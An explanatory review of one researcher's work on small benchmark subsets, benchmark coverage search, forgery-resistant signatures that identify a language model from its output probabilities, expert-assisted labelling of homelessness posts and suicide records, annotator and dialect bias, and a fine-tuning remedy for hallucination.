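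Developers often compare models of the same size, which tend to have similar scores. Among 32 models with eight billion parameters, most scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. With 25 questions, no method could reliably detect a gap of less than 5 points, and 51% of the pairs were no more than 5 points apart. With 1,000 questions, most methods could detect a gap of 2 points, but 21% of pairs were still too close to distinguish. Small tests are better at identifying the top model than at comparing similar models, because the top model is usually well ahead of most others.

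Yauney and colleagues conclude that 10 well-chosen questions are enough for a rough idea of a model's ability, but close comparisons need hundreds. At that size, random sampling seems the sensible default because it is simple and doesn't require results from other models. However, MDAD uses the full benchmark as the ground truth. If a benchmark has artifacts like those in SNLI, a small version that agrees with it perfectly will have the same fault.

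### Checking what a benchmark covers

*BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool for checking whether benchmark questions test the right thing, since a reliable ranking is of little use if they don't. A user types in what they need tested, such as "programming in Go", and a language model writes three sample test questions for it. The tool then finds the most similar items among about 70,000 from more than 20 sets of benchmarks, and another model call removes those clearly off-topic. A search takes about five seconds.

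The results can reveal poor coverage. Changing "Python" to "Go" sharply reduces the number of matching items, so a high score for "programming" may mostly reflect skill in Python. The results can also show that tests of the same ability rank models differently. Some of the top models on a multiple-choice test about Hinduism came almost last on HellaSwag items about the religion, which require a model to complete a passage. The difference in format may explain some of the reversal, so users still need to read the items.

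An AI judge rated 89% of the top 20 results at least partly relevant for broad topics and 84% for general skills, but only 56% for specific applications such as winter gardening tips. The lower figure matters because users most need help with specific applications, although a search tool can't find items that nobody has written. The team also had 10 NLP practitioners rate results.

### Why outputs can identify a model

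A company that sells access to a private model could change it without telling customers, or deny that the model produced a harmful answer. Since 2024, Swayamdipta has worked with Matthew Finlayson and Xiang Ren on model signatures, mathematical properties of a model's outputs that identify the model. The signatures are in the numbers the model computes to generate text, so they cannot be used to identify a model from ordinary chatbot text alone.

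Before choosing a token, a model sums up the text so far in a list of numbers called the hidden state. Its final layer turns this list into a score for every token it knows. Suppose a tiny model knows three tokens, has a hidden state of two numbers, a and b, and computes:

cat = a, dog = b, fish = a + b

The model can give the scores 2, 1 and 3, but never 2, 1 and 0, whatever the input text. Plotted as points in three-dimensional space, its possible outputs all lie on one plane. A second model that computes fish = a − b has a different plane, so most outputs of one model could not have come from the other.

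Real models have the same limit on a larger scale. Olmo 3 8B, an open model, has 100,352 tokens and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. Researchers call the limit the softmax bottleneck, after the function that turns scores into probabilities, and had described it by 2018. It also applies to probabilities when there are many more tokens than hidden numbers. (With only three tokens, converting to probabilities would remove it, which is why the example uses scores.)

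Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) used this sheet as a signature to identify the model behind an output in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They prove that a hidden state of d numbers can produce scores in at most d dimensions. To check an output, a verifier needs the probabilities of all the tokens at one step and a description of the model's sheet, but not the prompt. In a test on Pythia 70M, a small open model, an output fitted the sheet of the version that produced it, but not the sheets of the versions saved just before or after.

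The signature can also show what kind of change a provider has made. If the outputs change but the sheet stays the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or only part of the model. If the sheet changes too, the final layer has changed. However, a company that copies an open model can escape detection by training it slightly further, so a failed match doesn't prove that a model wasn't copied. Anyone with enough of a model's outputs can also easily forge the signature by inventing others that fit its sheet. The same geometry can also expose private details of a model.

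### The ellipse signature

Nearly all current models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length just before the final layer. In the tiny model, this could mean a² + b² = 1, which puts the hidden state on a circle. The final layer stretches the circle into an ellipse on the sheet. The scores 0.6, 0.8 and 1.4 are on this ellipse, while 2, 1 and 3 are elsewhere on the sheet. A team led by Nicholas Carlini had already noted this shape. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025), presented at ICLR 2026, introduced a way to identify models by their ellipses.

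The verifier needs the probabilities from a single step and the numbers that describe the ellipse, but not the prompt or the rest of the model. The team tested outputs from four open models, first adjusting each output to fit the other models' sheets so that the older signature could not identify its source. Each output was always closest to the ellipse of the model that produced it, by several orders of magnitude.

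"Forgery-resistant" here means that nobody knows a practical way to produce a new output on the ellipse without the model's parameters. The only known approach is to work out the whole ellipse from past outputs. The team showed that a forger relying on outputs alone needs a number of them that grows with the square of the hidden state's size. The computing time for the known approach grows with the sixth power of that size. For a model with 70 billion parameters, they estimated that the outputs would cost over $16 million and the computation would take thousands of years, though they warn that the time is a rough extrapolation. They avoid the word "unforgeable" because they do not prove that the computation has no shortcut.

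They suggest that a trusted third party could hold each provider's ellipse and settle disputes about who produced an output. But that party would know the ellipse, so it could forge outputs itself. An outsider could also join genuine outputs from different conversations into a false one. Catching this would require a record of every output or a check that the steps fit together. Most commercial providers also don't release the probabilities the method needs.

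### Token rankings

*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson et al., 2026), by the same three researchers and Andreas Grivas of the University of Edinburgh, uses only the order of the tokens from most to least probable, without needing their probabilities. In the tiny model, all six orders of three tokens are possible, but with a fourth token a typical final layer would allow only 12 of 24. With seven tokens and three hidden numbers, it allows 352 of 5,040. The researchers prove that, when the hidden state is at most half the size of the vocabulary, the share of orders that are possible shrinks faster than exponentially as the hidden state grows.

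A verifier needs a few rankings and the final layer of the suspected model. A standard optimisation program then checks whether any hidden state could produce each ranking. Someone could use this to test a file alleged to be a leaked copy of a private model. If the file's final layer cannot produce the real model's rankings, the file is not a true copy.

The check can detect very small changes to a model. One further training step on Pythia 70M changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, yet the new version could not produce any of 100 full rankings from the old one. Part of a ranking can be enough, as when the top 2,481 tokens from Olmo 3 8B ruled out a version of the same model with further training. The authors recommend that providers release only as many top tokens as there are numbers in the hidden state, which should identify the model while protecting its weights.

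In this paper, "unforgeable" means that forgery is computationally hard. A forger has to build a final layer that can produce a given set of rankings, and the authors prove that this is at least as hard as any problem in NP, a large class that includes many famously difficult puzzles. Most computer scientists believe that no method can quickly solve every case of a problem this hard.

The proof uses a hidden state of two numbers. As the hidden state turns through half a circle, neighbouring tokens in the ranking swap places, and each pair of tokens swaps exactly once. Some sequences of swaps follow these rules, but no final layer can produce them. The smallest example has five tokens. Mathematicians had already shown that telling which sequences are possible is hard, and a fast method of forging signatures would also solve that problem.

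This is weaker than the title suggests. The proof shows that some cases are hard, but cryptography needs typical cases to be hard, and the authors say their result is not known to be cryptographically secure. They also tried to forge a small random final layer, with 128 tokens and 64 hidden numbers. Their method usually failed when it had to match more than 50 rankings. When it succeeded with 48, the copy could not produce any of 2,000 other rankings from the original.

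The proof also covers only forging a final layer. For both the ellipse and the rankings, it is still unknown whether someone could forge a single output that passes the check. That is the kind of forgery that would matter in a dispute over who produced a harmful answer.

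## Work on social problems and public views on AI safety

Swayamdipta also studies how language models can help experts who work on social problems, and where models and the people who label their data treat some groups unfairly. Her doctoral student Jaspreet Ranjit led the two largest projects to help such experts, with colleagues from USC's school of social work.

### Attitudes to homelessness

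Advocacy groups follow public opinion to win support for reforms, but nobody can read millions of social media posts by hand. Ranjit, Joshi and colleagues (2024) used a language model to help with this task in *OATH-Frames*. OATH stands for Online Attitudes Towards Homelessness, and a frame is the angle from which someone presents an issue. The team collected Twitter posts from 2021 to 2023 that contained the word "homeless". Four social-work experts each sorted a sample of 100 posts by attitude, compared their groupings, and repeated this on new samples until they had a stable set of nine attitudes. More than half of the posts expressed several attitudes at once.

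| Attitude | Experts | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 checked by an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism of government | 65 | 70 | 72 |
| Money and aid | 60 | 58 | 61 |
| Criticism of society | 43 | 46 | 50 |
| Solutions and charity | 69 | 62 | 65 |
| Personal encounter with a homeless person | 45 | 45 | 52 |
| Portrayal in the media | 70 | 50 | 63 |
| "Not in my backyard" | 17 | 30 | 39 |
| Who deserves help | 58 | 46 | 63 |
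| Harmful generalisation | 53 | 49 | 51 |

The figures are F1 scores out of 100, which measure both how accurate and how complete the labelling is. Because the labels are matters of judgment, the team treated each of six experts in turn as correct and averaged the results. The first column therefore measures agreement among the experts, which was only moderate.

In the assisted version, GPT-4 suggested labels and an expert removed the wrong ones, which cut the time per post from 187 seconds to 29. The overall F1 was 52, compared with 55 for the experts and 46 for GPT-4 alone. The 3-point loss comes from a tenth category, whether a post expresses a public attitude to homelessness at all, where the experts scored 75 and the assisted labels scored 4. On the nine attitudes alone, the assisted labels average about 57 and the experts about 53. GPT-4 therefore helped experts sort relevant posts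 but was very poor at deciding which posts were relevant. An expert who only removes labels can't restore an attitude that GPT-4 missed.

The team then trained a smaller model, Flan-T5-Large, on about 4,100 posts labelled by experts and another 4,100 labelled with GPT-4's help. It labelled 2.4 million posts. Several patterns stood out:

- Posts that mentioned California, Washington or Oregon most often contained harmful generalisations. Posts about New York more often discussed money and who deserves help.
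- When people compared homeless Americans with Ukrainians, they mostly criticised the government or asked for money. Comparisons with immigrants drew more nationalism, harmful generalisations and talk of moving people elsewhere.
- Several attitudes peaked in December 2022, when Congress was considering $44.9 billion in aid for Ukraine.

The team suspects that homelessness is more visible on the west coast. In California 68% of homeless people were unsheltered, compared with 4.9% in New York. Across nine states and Washington, DC, the unsheltered share accounted for 45% of the variation in harmful generalisations. This correlation is among ten places and rests on only about 12,000 posts that named one of them. People who mention a place in a post may also live elsewhere.

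Treating these results as public opinion has wider problems. Twitter users are not a cross-section of the country, and the team knew nothing about who wrote each post. It searched for a single word and left out posts by people describing their own homelessness. The model that labelled the 2.4 million posts had an F1 of only 50 on held-out examples, so small differences between groups could come from its errors, though the large swings over time are easier to believe.

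Most posts that the experts marked as harmful generalisations scored below 0.5 out of 1 on Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity detector. An insult such as "you look homeless" contains no word that such a system would obviously catch.

### Suicide prevention

The US National Violent Death Reporting System holds records of more than 270,000 suicides from 2003 to 2019. For each death, trained staff read coroner and police reports and fill in hundreds of fields, such as whether the person had lost a home. The work is slow and distressing, and a second person checks only about 5% of it. In *Uncovering Intervention Opportunities for Suicide Prevention with Language Model Assistants*, Ranjit, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could help with this work. They ran open models on their own computers so that no records went to an outside company.

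The best model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, read the written summaries and answered 50 yes-or-no questions using the official instructions. It matched the staff's answers 85% of the time on a sample with equal numbers of yes and no answers. Agreement was above 95% on whether someone had pulled a trigger unintentionally, but only about 67% on whether the person had a mental health problem. When the team examined errors on two mental health questions, 70% of the false alarms were based on circumstances such as money trouble, which the instructions don't count as evidence.

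A suicide-prevention expert on the team, with 15 years of experience, then reviewed 300 cases without seeing the model's or the staff's answers. All the cases came from six questions on which the two often disagreed. The official record conflicted with the written summary in 38% of the cases where the model and staff disagreed, compared with 13% where they agreed. Disagreement is therefore a good way to choose records for a second look. But since every answer was yes or no, the expert sided with the staff in the other 62% of disagreements, so letting the model overwrite the records would add more errors than it removed. The team advises against using the model to check the mental health questions.

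The system has no field for contact with lawyers, although people facing eviction, divorce or a custody battle often need a lawyer. Experts normally spend weeks writing the instructions for a new field. In the team's method, the model starts with almost no instructions and labels five cases at a time. An expert corrects its mistakes and explains them, and the model rewrites the instructions before the next batch. Writing the instructions this way took 3.5 hours of an expert's time and 125 cases, compared with about four weeks and 350 cases by hand. On 634 test cases, the model scored an F1 of 80 with the new instructions, 78 with the handwritten ones and 57 with neither.

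The model found signs of contact with legal professionals in 12.7% of an expanded set of 756,000 summaries, or about 96,000. Many deaths have two summaries, so this is not a count of people. Only 0.53% of summaries mentioned a legal professional directly. In the other 12.16%, the model inferred contact from events such as a custody dispute. Ranjit and colleagues suggest training lawyers to recognise clients at risk, and cite a survey in which 65% of lawyers had never had such training and 40% had lost a client to suicide. The result is a good reason to study lawyers' role in prevention, but the team has not tested whether training them would save lives.

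### Who decides what is toxic

Both projects depend on expert labels, and labels also reflect the people who give them. While at AI2, Swayamdipta worked on a study of this problem led by Maarten Sap, *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021). The study asked Americans to rate how offensive and how racist they found social media posts, then measured their beliefs with questionnaires.

In the first experiment, 641 people rated the same 15 posts. Five were racist towards Black people, five contained swearing, and five were harmless and written in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans. The team calculated correlations between beliefs and ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

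People's beliefs were strongly linked to how they rated the anti-Black posts. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the posts as less racist (−0.57), as did conservatives (−0.44). People who thought hate speech does harm rated them as more racist (0.53). People with more traditional values rated swearing as more offensive (0.25).

The evidence on dialect is weaker. Raters' racist beliefs had a correlation of only 0.09 with rating the African American English posts as racist, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. In a second experiment, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post. Conservatives were again more likely to rate posts in the dialect as racist, and the pattern was clearer this time, but many of these posts also contained swearing or slurs. The raters' race made no detectable difference in either experiment.

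Averaging a handful of ratings into one "correct" label hides all this, and a model trained on the labels learns the views of the people who gave them. Sap and colleagues looked for signs of this in Perspective API. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people low in them. The difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and they call this part of the study a pilot. They recommend that people who build such datasets report the raters' backgrounds and attitudes along with the labels.

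### Dialect bias in side-by-side comparisons

Swayamdipta's lab studied dialect again in 2026, this time with models as the raters. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon et al., 2026) used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a version that crowd workers had rewritten in standard American English. Three models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. They rated each tweet alone and then with both versions shown together, as a model might when an employer asks it to rank job applicants.

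The team measured the gap between versions with Cohen's d, the average difference in ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences. A value of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The models already favoured standard English when they rated each version separately, and the gap for how articulate the tweets seemed was between 0.59 and 0.69 for all three models. Showing the models both versions together widened most gaps, and the average d for DeepSeek-V3 rose by 52%. Naming the dialects in the side-by-side prompt widened the gaps further for DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model.

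This is a useful warning for anyone who tests a model one text at a time and then uses it to compare people. But the effect is less general than the title suggests, since other versions of Llama did not consistently show it when the prompt didn't name the dialects. The rewritten tweets may also read as more polished, which could explain some of the gap in how articulate they seemed. The study covers ratings of tweets, so it doesn't show how often the bias would change a hiring decision.

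The team tried to remove the bias by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to score both versions of a tweet as it had scored the standard one. When the model rated the versions separately, fine-tuning narrowed the gap on half the traits, although the paper is inconsistent about which ones. In side-by-side comparisons, the gap narrowed on four traits and widened on eight. Telling the model to be fair sometimes worked better, but the results varied with the wording and from run to run.

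### Public statements

In November 2022, Swayamdipta contributed to Tammy Xu's *MIT Technology Review* article *We could run out of data to train AI language programs*. According to USC Viterbi, she discussed ways for developers to overcome the shortage. The article followed a forecast in *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) that developers would exhaust the supply of high-quality text before 2026. The researchers later revised their forecast and estimated that public text would run out between 2026 and 2032, as O'Brien (2024) reported for the Associated Press.

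In her October 2023 interview with USC Viterbi, Swayamdipta welcomed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which could solve problems that people had thought impossible for machines. But she said researchers were only beginning to understand the biases and ethical problems of such models. She said there were "no concrete solutions" yet for hallucination (confident false statements) or copyright infringement.

She was also concerned about biases that are hard to see. Models could easily detect slurs, she said, but struggled with subtler insults that depend on context. Her lab wanted to teach models explicitly that people disagree about what counts as hate speech, and to automatically find the examples that most need human inspection.

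Researchers have since made progress on one cause of hallucination. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found that when a model learns new facts during fine-tuning, it starts making errors on facts it previously got right. Guy Kaplan of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem then led a team, including Gekhman and Swayamdipta, that developed a remedy in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026).

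The team fine-tuned models on 8,000 questions they could already answer and 8,000 they could not, then tested them on other questions they had known beforehand. With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on those fell from a peak of 93% to 78%. Without the new facts in training, it stayed at about 96%, so fine-tuning alone was not the cause. The remedy, self-distillation, has three steps:

1. Train the model briefly on questions it can already answer, so that it learns the format.
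2. Save a frozen copy.
3. Train on everything, with a penalty when the model's predictions drift from the copy's.

total loss = loss on the training answers + λ × distance from the copy's predictions

The distance is a form of KL divergence, which MAUVE also uses, and λ sets the weight of the penalty (1 in the main tests). The penalty cut the loss of old knowledge from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as without it. When new facts are unwanted, developers can update only the model's attention layers, which pass information between tokens. That kept accuracy on old facts at 93%, but the model learned only 1% of the new ones.

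Kaplan and colleagues also tested why models forget, using invented places. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random codes. After the model learned a million facts about places with realistic names, its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points. With codes, it fell by at most 4 points. Interference explains this better than a lack of room in the model, which should have caused similar damage in both cases. A model represents similar names in similar ways, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also shifts its answer for Milan towards Greece. With 10,000 facts, the loss in accuracy rose steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the invented names became more like real ones.

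The remedy also worked on Alpaca, a more ordinary set of training instructions, where it reduced the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7 without making the answers worse. So by 2026 there was a solution to part of the problem Swayamdipta had described. It applies only to facts that a model knew before fine-tuning, and the team tested it only on models with up to eight billion parameters.

As of early 2026, Swayamdipta says on her homepage that her goal is to make AI systems reliable enough for people to deploy widely and safely, especially where they affect society. She asks whether good performance on a test means that a model is safe in a real application, and how to evaluate a model when nobody knows the right answer. She also asks what researchers can learn from a model's internal geometry about how it works, and which human abilities AI can and can't complement. On an older version of the page,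 she described her interests as generating and evaluating language from a data-centric perspective, so safety is now more prominent in how she presents her work. She does not discuss extinction risk, a pause in AI development or AI legislation on the current homepage or in the 2023 interview.

In January 2026, Swayamdipta made her first podcast appearance, on the Women in AI Research episode "AI Safety Beyond Benchmarks". The podcast's description says that the hardest questions about more capable models now include safety, interpretation and control as well as performance. Its listed topics include the loss of privacy from personalized models, their effect on users' control, the evidence people need before they trust a model, and how outsiders can sometimes infer a model's hidden inputs from its outputs. The wording is the podcast's rather than Swayamdipta's, but it fits the questions on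 her homepage, and the episode's reading list includes both the homelessness and suicide-prevention studies.
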